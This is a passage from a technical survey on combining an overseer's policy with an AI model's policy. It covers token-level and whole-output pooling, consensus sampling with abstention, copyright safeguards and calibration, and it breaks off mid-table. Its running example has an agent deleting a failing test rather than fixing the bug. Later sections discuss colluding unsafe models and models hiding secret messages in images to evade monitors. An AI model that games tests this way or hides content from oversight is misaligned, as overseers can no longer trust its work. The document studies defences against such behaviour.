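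Opening the source file and fixing the bug is the only complete output that both policies can produce. A geometric or multiplicative pool over whole outputs therefore gives it a probability of 1 and never opens the test file. The token-level pool opens the test file half the time, because each policy does. After opening it, the pool has no possible next step, because at least one policy gives each option a probability of zero.

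When small probabilities replace the zeros, the token-level pool always has a continuation, but it may be a bad one. Suppose that after opening the test file, the overseer deletes the test one time in a thousand and otherwise comments, while the model does the reverse. Equally weighted geometric pools then give:

| Complete output | Overseer | Model | Whole-output pool | Token-level pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
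| Open source file, fix bug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| Open test file, add comment | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Open test file, delete test | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The whole-output pool makes deletion about 60 times as likely as the overseer does, and the token-level pool makes it 500 times as likely. The reason is in the rescaling. The token-level geometric pool gives an output of T tokens the probability

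o(y)^w · m(y)^(1 − w) / ( Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T )

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the rescaling factors at the successive steps. The whole-output pool has the same numerator but divides every output by the same Z. A step's factor is small when the policies disagree there, so dividing by it raises the probability of exactly those outputs that lead into disagreement. In the example, the factor after opening the test file is only 0.063.

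Many mild disagreements have the same effect. If opening the test file led to 20 further steps with a factor of 0.8 each, and the policies agreed completely after opening the source file, the whole-output pool would open the test file about 1 percent of the time. The token-level pool would still open it half the time.

A hard veto holds whether the policies are pooled token by token or over whole outputs. If the overseer gives a complete output probability zero, at least one step in that output has probability zero under o, and a geometric pool never takes that step. But pooling token by token can leave the agent stuck. Mixing a little of o into m before pooling prevents this, and is the same repair as for missing requests for help. The agent would then open the test file half the time and add a comment.

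The two geometric pools are the same when the rescaling factors don't depend on earlier choices. For example, an agent that handles ten unrelated failing tests in a day can pool its policies for each test separately and get the same distribution as if it had pooled them over the whole day's work.

### Rules and cutoffs applied at every token

A system that enforces a written rule during generation usually removes the forbidden next tokens and rescales the rest, which has the same effect as local pooling. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits, with all eight strings equally likely. A rule requires exactly one 1, so 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability one third. When the system applies the rule digit by digit, it starts with 0 or 1 equally often, since both can lead to a valid string.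 After a 1, only 100 is possible, so that string gets probability one half, and the other two get one quarter each.

The output always follows the rule here, but the relative probabilities of the permitted strings are wrong. This happens because the system picks the first digit without looking ahead to how many valid strings start with each digit, which is two for 0 and one for 1.

Cutoffs have this problem too. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) shows that removing improbable tokens and rescaling at every step changes the relative probabilities of the remaining strings, whereas rescaling once over all remaining strings does not. An overseer who uses a cutoff to turn small probabilities into vetoes should therefore expect it to change the relative probabilities of permitted outputs as well, at least when the system applies the cutoff token by token.

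### Linear mixing and a veto that both policies share

Token-level linear pooling can produce an output that has zero probability under both policies. Suppose an agent writes two-word commands. The overseer always writes "delete logs", and the model always writes "run tests". A language model has a next-token distribution even after text it would never write. Suppose both would continue "run" with "tests", and the model would also continue "delete" with "tests".

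With equal weights, the token-level pool starts with "delete" half the time and then continues with "logs" or "tests" equally often. It therefore writes "delete tests" a quarter of the time, taking the first word from the overseer's policy and the second from the model's, although both policies give that command a probability of zero. Raising the overseer's weight to 0.9 only lowers the probability of "delete tests" to 9 percent.

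Linear pooling satisfies zero preservation, the axiom that covers such unanimous vetoes, but only for the probabilities it pools. A token-level pool gives a next token zero probability when both policies do. Each word in "delete tests" has a positive probability under one of the policies, so the axiom does not rule out the phrase.

With a whole-output linear pool, the result is "delete logs" half the time and "run tests" half the time, because a single coin toss at the start picks the policy that writes everything. Token-level averaging is equivalent to a new toss for every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, use this equivalence to speed up ensembles of language models. The usual method runs every model for every token and averages their probabilities. Running only one randomly chosen model per token gives the same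 distribution and was 1.78 to 2.68 times faster in their tests.

A system can also generate from the whole-output linear pool one token at a time, provided that it updates the weights. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, give the rule for any number of models. With two, the overseer's weight after some text x is

w · o(x) / ( w · o(x) + (1 − w) · m(x) )

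A Bayesian imitator updates its hypotheses in the same way. After "delete", the model's weight is zero, so the next word has to be "logs".

Updating the weights makes the output coherent but removes the overseer when the overseer is most needed. If the text starts with something the overseer would never write, the overseer's weight falls to zero for the rest of the output. Over a long text, the weight usually moves close to 0 or 1 even if neither policy gives the text a probability of exactly zero, as it must if a single policy wrote everything.

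The level of mixing also changes how harm is spread over time. In the original coding example, the model deletes a failing test a quarter of the time and the overseer never does. Over ten unrelated tests, an equally weighted linear pool deletes 1.25 tests on average, whether the system picks a policy once for all ten or picks again for each test. It deletes nothing in 53 percent of runs if it picks once, but in only 26 percent if it picks for each test.

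In ordinary ensembles, the choice of level has had little effect. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models and six speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting points, then combined them both ways:

| | Single model | Whole-output average | Token-level average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 45.4 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
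| Clear speech, word error rate | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Difficult speech, word error rate | 14.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

Malinin and Gales suspect that token-level averaging did slightly better because their search method also selects output token by token. They add that the models in such an ensemble may agree on familiar inputs, which would make the two averages nearly equal. An overseer's policy and a model's policy may differ a lot, so these results give little reason to expect the same when combining those two.

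### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues' family of generalized means includes the linear, geometric and minimum pools. They tested how much it matters whether a product is computed token by token or over whole outputs. They gave the language model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for continuations that were likely after both. A good combination should favour physicists who also write.

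They used the token-level product to generate 200 completions and scored each in two ways. The local score was the product of the rescaled next-token probabilities. For the global score, they multiplied the probabilities of the entire completion after each of the two prompts, then rescaled over the 200 completions. They compared both scores with the probability of each completion after a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is".

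Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.958 between the global scores and this standard, but only 0.090 for the local scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The local product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words like "a" and "my" are likely openings after either prompt, so the token-level product gives them high probability, even if the completions they lead to are unlikely under the whole-output product. The coding agent opens the test file for the same reason.

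This was a small demonstration with an old model and one pair of prompts. The 200 completions also came from the token-level product, so the comparison left out strings that it would rarely generate.

### Sampling from the whole-output pool

To approximate a whole-output pool, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops several candidate texts in parallel and weights them by how well they fit the target distribution. Each candidate, or particle, is a partial text with a weight. For a geometric pool, the algorithm works as follows:

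1. Start with a number of empty texts, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend every unfinished text by one token, sampled from the token-level pool.
3. Multiply the text's weight by the rescaling factor Z_t that the token-level pool used at that step.
4. If a few texts hold most of the weight, draw a new set of texts from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give all of them the average weight.
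5. Repeat from the second step until every text has ended. The normalized weights are then the estimated probabilities of the finished texts.

The third step multiplies by the rescaling factors, which cancels the division that makes the token-level pool differ from the whole-output pool. For other rules, the algorithm pools the members' probabilities for the entire text so far and uses the result to choose tokens and update the weights. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true whole-output pool as the number of particles grows. With a single particle, the method reduces to token-level pooling.

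In the soft-veto example, the token-level pool deletes the test 25 percent of the time and the exact whole-output pool 3.0 percent. A system that runs only ten particles and picks one finished text according to the weights already comes close to the exact pool, deleting the test about 3.6 percent of the time. With hard vetoes, particles that open the test file get a weight of zero at the next step. The system then has no output only if all ten particles start by opening the file, which happens about once in a thousand runs. It never violates the veto, whatever the number of particles.

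The main drawback is time. When Llama-3.1-8B generated structured data in JSON format, one answer took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.93 seconds with token-level pooling, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Two models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, so Chan and colleagues convert both models' distributions into distributions over bytes, the units in which computers store text. With this conversion, one answer took between 76 and 155 seconds with ten particles.

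### What the accuracy tests found

Chan and colleagues tested whole-output pools with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They combined either one model under two prompts or two models under the same prompt. The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, writing SQL database queries, writing JSON that fits a given specification, solving school mathematics problems, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU). They used 100 examples per task, ten particles and equal weights. They measured expected accuracy, the total probability that a pool gives to correct answers.

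By this measure, a whole-output linear pool, which they call a mixture, cannot beat its best member. The proof takes one line. Let correct(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The pool's expected accuracy is then

sum over y of ( w · o(y) + (1 − w) · m(y) ) · correct(y) = w · accuracy(o) + (1 − w) · accuracy(m)

and a weighted average is never greater than its largest member. The bound applies to sampled answers. A system that searches for the most probable answer can do better, as the whole-output averages of Malinin and Gales did. The same equation holds with "harmful" in place of "correct", so a whole-output linear pool never causes harm more often than its worse member. Token-level linear pools have no such guarantee, as the command "delete tests" shows.

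Geometric and minimum pools can beat both members because they concentrate probability on answers that both consider likely. If two members make different mistakes but share the correct answer, pooling removes mistakes faster than correct answers. For Llama with two prompts, the percentages of expected accuracy were:

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Geometric | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
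| Word sorting | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| SQL queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| JSON | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School mathematics | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| MMLU | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

Across the three models and five tasks, the minimum pool beat the better prompt in 9 of 15 cases and the geometric pool did so in 8, though some of these leads were within the margin of error. Neither pool helped any model on the multiple-choice questions. Phi-4 gained most on mathematics, where its two prompts scored 15.4 and 5.3 percent and the geometric pool scored 33.1. On the same task, Qwen's prompts scored 84.8 and 66.8 percent, and the geometric pool scored 77.2, below the better prompt. Chan and colleagues found that pools helped most on examples where both members did moderately well, and helped little when one member already succeeded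 or both failed.

Some of the differences come from the approximation. Both Llama prompts scored about 37 percent on SQL queries, so an exact linear pool would also score about 37 percent, but the estimate with ten particles was 39.3 percent. An error of about two points matters when the gains from other rules are between three and six points.

Better sampling also raised accuracy in some cases. On word sorting with Phi-4, moving from token-level combination to sampling with ten particles raised accuracy from 26.6 to 29.0 percent for the minimum pool and from 26.2 to 28.5 percent for the geometric pool. Most of the improvement seems to come from the weights, since results were about the same when Chan and colleagues never redrew the particles.

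These tests all measured accuracy, not safety. No member represented an overseer, no output was forbidden, and nobody measured how probable outputs were under the pools when they were very improbable under one member. The results do show that strict pooling rules need not make a system less useful. Chan and colleagues did not test larger models or models trained for long reasoning. Rescaling errors could accumulate more in the reasoning models, whose outputs run to many thousands of tokens.

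### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's actions change the situations in which it acts later, so pooling policies has the same problem as pooling token probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the closely related question of whether the geometric pool of two policies, each trained for its own reward, is the best policy for the average of the two rewards.

The theory concerns maximum-entropy policies, which maximize reward plus an entropy bonus scaled by α. Each has a value function Q(s, a), the expected total of reward and later bonuses after taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp( Q(s, a)/α ). Averaging two value functions therefore gives the geometric pool of the two policies, just as averaging logits does.

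The averaged value function is usually too high. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting policy optimistic, because it acts as if the agent could achieve the best future for both rewards at once. If one reward is at the left end of a corridor and the other at the right, no agent can collect both at the same time. In a simulated grid with this layout, the pooled policy did not commit to either direction.

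A harder example has three rewarded squares. Two are close together, one worth 1 point under only the first reward and the other worth 1 point under only the second. The third is in a different direction and is worth 0.75 points under both. Averaged over the two rewards, the first two squares are worth 0.5 points each and the third is worth 0.75, so the agent should go to the third. But both original policies head toward the first two, and so does the geometric pool, because the policies agree on every step until they are nearly there.

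Hunt and colleagues derive an exact correction. The best policy for the averaged reward is the geometric pool multiplied by exp( −C(s, a)/α ) and rescaled, where C(s, a) is the cost of future disagreement. With weight w on policy o, it satisfies

C(s, a) = −α · γ · average over next situations s′ of log( sum over a′ of o(a′|s′)^w · m(a′|s′)^(1 − w) · exp( −C(s′, a′)/α ) )

where γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If there is no disagreement after the next step, the sum is the geometric pool's rescaling factor Z in the next situation. An action that leads to a small Z therefore has a high cost.

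When a language model writes text, the next situation is always the old text plus the new token, so without discounting, the corrected policy is exactly the next-token distribution of the whole-output geometric pool. In the coding example with the soft veto, opening the test file leads to a Z of 0.063, so its probability falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent, which is the total for its two rows in the table. The correction also applies to an overseer's policy that nobody trained on a reward, because any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for a reward equal to α times its own log-probabilities.

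If the environment is partly random, the corrected policy differs from a pool over complete histories. Such a pool would also raise the probability of chance events that keep the two policies in agreement, and an agent cannot control those events. The correction instead averages the penalty for disagreement over what may happen next.

Hunt and colleagues trained a network to estimate C in simulations with a moving point, a robotic arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. The corrected policies usually reached the square with the shared reward, while plain geometric pools mostly did not. The network has to learn C for each pair of policies and each weight, which becomes much harder with more than two policies.

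Without the correction, the possible loss depends on how much the policies disagree. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, prove that the averaged value function exceeds the true one by at most the worst-case total divergence between the policies over the agent's future situations. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the average is exact when only one step remains and that the error grows with the number of steps. The divergence is infinite if each policy always takes a single action and those actions differ. Pooling is thus safest for short tasks and for policies whose likely actions overlap.

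Haarnoja and colleagues also tried uncorrected pooling on a real robotic arm. One policy stacked Lego blocks, and another avoided an obstacle in the way. In ten trials, the stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy never stacked them in its ten trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten of its trials.

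This experiment is closer to oversight than the accuracy tests are, since one of the policies existed to prevent a particular kind of harm. It was also a favourable case, because the arm could go around the obstacle and still reach the block, so many movements were acceptable under both policies. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

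## Letting the combination abstain

When two policies share fewer acceptable actions than the robotic arm's did, a classical pool's probabilities must still add up to one, so the pool makes some actions more probable than at least one policy does. A system that may abstain, meaning return no action, doesn't have to assign all of the probability to actions, so it can offer a stronger guarantee.

### The cost of rescaling

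A combination that always acts can keep every output's probability at or below the overseer's, o(y), only by copying the overseer exactly, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. It could also stay at or below the model's probabilities only if o and m were identical.

The minimum pool avoids this because its total, Z, can be less than one. For any set S of outputs,

sum over y in S of min( o(y), m(y) ) ≤ the smaller of o(S) and m(S)

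so the pool makes no set of outputs more likely than either policy does. In the coding example, Z is 0.55 and the system abstains the other 45 percent of the time.

Rescaling divides every probability by Z, which weakens the bound by a factor of 1/Z. The factor is 1.8 in the example, but it would be 100 if the policies overlapped by 0.01. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always acts has a smaller worst-case factor against both policies. Any other distribution must add up to one, so it must exceed the rescaled minimum at some output. Its probability there is more than 1/Z times the smaller of the two original probabilities. For example, the multiplicative pool stays within 1.6 times the overseer's probabilities but gives a careful fix twice the model's probability.

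A bound against both policies is useful when nobody knows which is safer on a given prompt. An overseer's policy learned from demonstrations may be worse than the model's in an unfamiliar project, and the model may have a hidden flaw that shows up on only a few prompts.

### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, extends the minimum pool to any number k of policies. The developer chooses R, the maximum number of rounds, and s, the number of policies whose safety sets the standard. Each round works as follows:

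1. Pick one of the k policies at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k policies gives y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. Otherwise, start another round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Let g(y) be the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. A round proposes y with a probability equal to the average of all k figures and then accepts it with the ratio in step 3, so it returns y with probability g(y). If Z is now the sum of g(y) over all outputs, a round fails with probability 1 − Z, and the system abstains with probability

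(1 − Z)^R

Now take any set U of harmful outputs. One round returns a member of U with probability g(U), so R rounds do so with probability at most R · g(U). For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no greater than the average over any fixed group of s policies. That includes the s policies that are least likely to produce something in U. Adding up over U gives

probability of harm ≤ R · ( average risk of the s safest policies )

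With two policies and s = 1, g is the minimum pool. In the coding example, the algorithm accepts a proposed careful fix 75 percent of the time, a quick patch 67 percent, a request for help 29 percent, and a deletion never. The results depend on the number of rounds:

| Rounds R | Careful fix | Quick patch | Ask for help | Delete the test | Abstain | Largest factor over either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
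| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.78 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |

The last column is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds R or 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same abstention rate has a lower worst-case factor. The overseer asks for help 30 percent of the time, but the system with three rounds asks only 8 percent of the time. If abstaining hands the task to the overseer, the system either asks for help or abstains 17 percent of the time with three rounds and 50 percent with one.

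### How many policies should set the standard

Setting s = 1 gives every member a hard veto, so a single member can force the system to abstain. Suppose we add a third policy that always emails the client. It gives the other four actions zero probability, and the first two policies never email the client. The smallest probability is then zero for every action, so Z is zero and the system never acts, however many rounds it runs.

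With s = 2, the combination of the same three policies can still act. For each of the original actions, the two smallest probabilities are zero and the minimum of o and m, so Z is half of 0.55, or 0.275. The system abstains 38 percent of the time if it is allowed three rounds and 4 percent if it is allowed ten. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version for cases where more than half of the policies are safe. If some group of k − s + 1 safe policies has a common overlap of Δ (delta), Z is at least Δ/s, whatever the unsafe policies do. This holds because only s − 1 policies are outside the group, so the s smallest probabilities for any output must include one from inside it.

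A larger s has a serious drawback for an overseer, who loses the hard veto. When the algorithm averages the two smallest probabilities, it excludes an output only if at least two policies give that output zero probability. Suppose the third policy always deletes the test. The three policies then delete it with probabilities 0, 0.25 and 1, and the two smallest average 0.125. One round returns some action 40 percent of the time and deletes the test 12.5 percent of the time, so 31 percent of the system's actions are deletions. The guarantee still holds, because the two safest policies also have an average risk of 0.125.

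A developer can restore the veto by adding a check before the third step that discards any candidate with zero probability under o. This can only lower g(y), so the bound on harm still applies. In the example, Z falls from 0.40 to 0.275 and the system abstains more often.

### Tests with hidden content

Kalai and colleagues designed the method for harms that people cannot see in an output. A model might plant a security flaw in a program or hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, and researchers have proved that no inspection can reliably find what some schemes hide. Comparing different models' probabilities for an output can still help, because a model that hides something in it usually gives it a far higher probability than honest models do.

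The comparison also limits how much information an unsafe policy can secretly convey. The algorithm behaves as if the safe policies supplied R candidates and the unsafe ones could influence only which candidate it returns or whether it abstains. A choice among these R + 1 options carries at most log2(R + 1) bits, which is two bits for three rounds.

The first test used random strings of 64 bits and three sources, with s = 2. One safe source was uniform, and the other gave each bit a 52 percent chance of being a one. The unsafe source was uniform except that it fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to spell a secret message. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each number of rounds R from 1 to 5, and the 95 percent confidence intervals were very narrow. The algorithm suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones, and it abstained less often with more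 rounds.

By the formula for g, about one consensus-sampling answer in 30,000 contains a 16-bit secret, compared with a third of the answers from an equal mixture of the sources. With a one-bit secret, about 70 percent of answers contain it, slightly more than the mixture's 67 percent. Consensus sampling gives no protection for a one-bit secret because the safe sources produce the same bit half the time.

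The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources were ordinary samples from the model. The third hid a made-up number in its images, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. With s = 2, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, whatever the number of rounds. Because there were only 30 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its unsafe rate runs from 0 to 12 percent. An equal mixture of the sources never abstained and had an unsafe rate of 33 percent, with an interval of 17 to 53 percent. The table shows how often consensus sampling abstained:

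| Rounds R | Observed abstention | 95% confidence interval | Predicted by (1 − Z)^R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20% to 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% to 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% to 12% | 6% |

The mixture's unsafe rate is one third because one of its three sources is unsafe. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, not a benchmark of sophisticated attacks. Their unsafe source was easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero. The two ordinary sources also shared a single distribution, so they overlapped perfectly. This makes Z one half, which gives the predictions in the last column. All of these predictions fall within the confidence intervals. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often two independently built image models would agree.

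The guarantee is most useful when the safe members' own risk is tiny. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai said that if a model has perhaps a 5 percent chance of being jailbroken, a bound ten times as high is of little use. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, where a particular trigger makes a model misbehave. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models, whereas a single jailbreak often works on many models.

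### The copyright method and its critics

Consensus sampling grew out of the copyright method of Vyas and colleagues, which never abstains. Their standard, near access-freeness, is a soft veto with R = 2^k for each protected work, in which a safe model trained without that work takes the overseer's place. To meet this standard, they split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If each work appears only once, one of the two models was trained without it. Dividing the minimum of the two distributions by its sum, Z, therefore gives a near access-free model with k = log2(1/Z). If a work can appear in up to n places, the data must be split into n + 1 parts.

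A second version starts from a model trained on all the data and resamples whenever an output is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under either half-model. Vyas and colleagues tested it on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training set. With a threshold of k = 500 bits, it rejected 3.5 percent of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture. They estimate that a safe model would reproduce a given image exactly with a probability of about 2^(−7680), so copying remains very unlikely even if that probability is multiplied by 2^500. The same threshold would give an overseer no protection against a short action such as deleting a test.

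Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the rescaled minimum can still reproduce a protected work word for word when a user describes only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose the model trained on the work always answers such a description with the work, while the other model gives the work a probability of one in a trillion. The minimum is then positive only for that work, and rescaling raises its probability from one in a trillion to one. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and three rounds would return the work with probability at most three in a trillion and otherwise abstain.

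Abstention does not solve the problem of repeated queries, which is the subject of Cohen's second theorem. For any k above zero, a model can stay within k bits of pure coin tosses on every query and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set. Each answer might be a coin toss weighted slightly toward one bit of the data, so that a single toss reveals almost nothing but thousands reveal the bit. Cohen's alternative definition therefore covers everything a user produces over a series of prompts, and compares it with what the same user would have produced with a model that never had access to the work.

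Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, raise two other objections to near access-freeness, both based on copyright law. They argue that it is too strict, because the law lets authors use a work's ideas and, in some cases, its wording, as in parody or short quotation. They also find it too lenient, because a "safe" model that never saw a work may have seen another text that copied it. Only the second objection applies to oversight, where a policy that developers trust may have learned a harmful habit from some other source.

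Cohen also reports practical doubts about whether anyone can remove enough duplicates from the data that large models need, but accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

### Answering where the first algorithm would abstain

Frequent abstention makes a system less useful. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, an algorithm that always answers. It runs the same R rounds but records the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each candidate, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the k policies assign to it, and it returns the candidate with the highest sum.

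The bound on harm then has a second term:

probability of harm ≤ R · ( average risk of the safe policies ) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ

Here ρ (rho) is the chance that the final step returns something harmful. Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially with R. That is reasonable when the overlap is large, but if Z is one in a million and R is 100, (1 − Z)^R is 0.9999 and the bound is barely more than ρ, which need not be related to the safe policies' risk.

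The final step can also override a hard veto. With one round and s = 1, the algorithm returns its only candidate whether or not it passed the acceptance test, so it is exactly the equally weighted linear pool. In the coding example, the one-round version deletes the test 12.5 percent of the time. With three rounds, the algorithm deletes the test whenever all three candidates are deletions, which happens on average once in 512 tasks.

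The final step can favor hidden content even more. In the image test's setting with two rounds, consensus sampling would abstain a quarter of the time. In most of those cases, at least one rejected candidate is the image with the hidden number. Its source gives it a probability of one, so it has the highest sum and is selected. Reliable Consensus Sampling would therefore return it about 22 percent of the time.

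Cui and colleagues report much better results for their algorithm, but their main measure treats abstention as failure. Their "safe rate" is the share of calls that a safe model ends up answering, and it rises from 20 to 83 percent when unsafe models are in the minority. They tested simulated policies based on the outputs of Qwen models, with 8,000 repetitions. Subtracting safe answers and abstentions from the total gives the share of calls that an unsafe model answered:

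| Unsafe models | Consensus sampling: abstains | Consensus sampling: unsafe model answers | Reliable version: unsafe model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 71.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half | 72.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | 83.0% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The original algorithm lets through about half as many answers from unsafe models in two of the three settings, but these make up a larger share of the answers it gives. When unsafe models collude, they supply 91 percent of its few answers, compared with 32 percent for the reliable version. Which figure matters depends on whether abstaining is acceptable. Neither figure measures harm directly, because an answer from an unsafe model may be harmless.

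Cui and colleagues add a feedback step for cases where someone later finds that an answer was unsafe. The system then stops using the model that had given the answer the highest probability on similar tasks. About 90 percent of the time, the step picked out a model that really was unsafe.

### Low overlap in long outputs

Overlap tends to shrink as outputs get longer. Vyas and colleagues measured overlap for pairs of small language models trained on separate halves of the same data. The average allowance per token, log2(1/Z), was 0.51 bits for models with 125 million parameters and 0.23 bits for models with 350 million. If the allowances added up, a 1,000-token reply from the larger models would need an allowance of 228 bits, and a system that required agreement on every token would almost never finish such a reply.

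The coding example shows the same decline. Suppose the agent handles several unrelated failing tests and treats the series as one output. The minimum of two probabilities never exceeds their geometric average, so the overlap is at most 0.793 for one test, 0.10 for ten and one in 100,000 for fifty. With fifty tests, the system would need at least about 100,000 rounds to have a good chance of acting.

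The decline may be less steep for real text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model adapts to what it has already written. For example, two models may prefer different punctuation, but if the first half of a text is in one style, both are likely to continue in that style.

Differences in wording also reduce overlap, even when the policies agree about what to do. In the earlier example where the careful fix could be written in two ways, the overlap falls from 0.55 to 0.35, so one round abstains 65 percent of the time. Comparing kinds of action instead of exact text would restore the overlap, but it would miss a flaw hidden in the text of a careful fix. That may be acceptable to an overseer who mainly wants to stop deletions.

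Models naturally overlap more on short, constrained outputs such as yes/no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models toward a common distribution, such as that of a small model too weak to hide anything. Larger models could give it hints or check its answers. The researchers leave most of this to future work.

They also describe a looser test that multiplies every acceptance probability by 2^L, capping the result at one. This lets the system answer far more often but raises the bound on harm from R to R · 2^L times the safe policies' risk. They justify this by arguing that an attacker who doesn't know the safe policies may do much less damage than the worst case.

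### Risk over repeated calls

The guarantee applies to each call separately, so the total risk it allows grows with the number of calls. If the safest policies cause harm once in a million calls and R is 3, the bound is three in a million. Angell and colleagues note that developers now deploy models to hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million users each made one call, the bound would allow an average of 300 harmful outputs. The limit on smuggled information grows in the same way, from two bits for one call to 2,000 bits for a thousand calls.

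Harm that needs several outputs together is harder to contain, because the increase in probability allowed for each output multiplies across the sequence. With three rounds per call in the coding example, each action can be up to 1.65 times as likely as under the overseer's policy, so a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to 1.65^10, or about 150, times as likely. Kalai and colleagues say their framework does not cover harms that arise only from multiple interactions.

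Retrying has a similar effect within a single task. Making up to three one-round calls, stopping at the first answer, is the same as making one call with three rounds. A user who resubmits a prompt until the system answers therefore gets the rescaled minimum, with its factor of 1/Z. A developer who wants the stated bound has to count retries toward R.

With one round per call and no retries, the factor is 1 at every step, and no sequence of actions is more likely than under the overseer's policy. The agent in the example would then get through ten unrelated tests without abstaining in only about one of every 400 runs.

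## Checking calibration after combining

The guarantees for abstention relate a combination's probabilities to those of its members, but not to outcomes. Calibration relates them to outcomes by requiring that they match observed frequencies. A combination of two calibrated members can be badly calibrated, and the size of the error depends largely on how much evidence the members share.

### When a policy can be calibrated

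A probability can be checked for calibration only if it is a forecast that can be compared with outcomes. If developers set an agent to ask for help 30 percent of the time, the 0.30 is a setting, and no outcome can show that it is wrong. Developers can test it if they treat it as a forecast of how often the overseer would ask, how often the overseer would approve, or how often asking turns out to be right.

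With language models, the probability usually expresses confidence in an answer. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes several ways to get this probability. Developers can estimate the probability that the model's statement is true, ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we sort forecasts into bins, take the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Forecasts can have a low error without being useful, since a forecaster who gives every question the overall frequency of "yes" is calibrated but doesn't show which questions are more likely to be "yes". The measure is also little use for checking soft vetoes,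 because with ten equal bins a forecast of one in a million falls into the same bin as one of 9 percent.

### Two signals that agree

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and two forecasters each have a signal that is right 80 percent of the time. Both signals point to yes. If the signals are independent given the answer, both point to yes in 0.8 · 0.8 = 64 percent of cases where the answer is yes and in 0.2 · 0.2 = 4 percent of cases where it is no. The odds of yes are therefore 16 to 1, and the correct probability is 0.94. If both forecasters have the same signal, their agreement adds no information, and the correct probability is 0.80.

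In an intermediate case, the forecasters see the same signal half the time and independent signals the other half, without knowing which. Both signals then point to yes in 72 percent of cases where the answer is yes and 12 percent of cases where it is no, which gives odds of 6 to 1 in favor of yes.

| Signals | Correct probability | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
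| Independent | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
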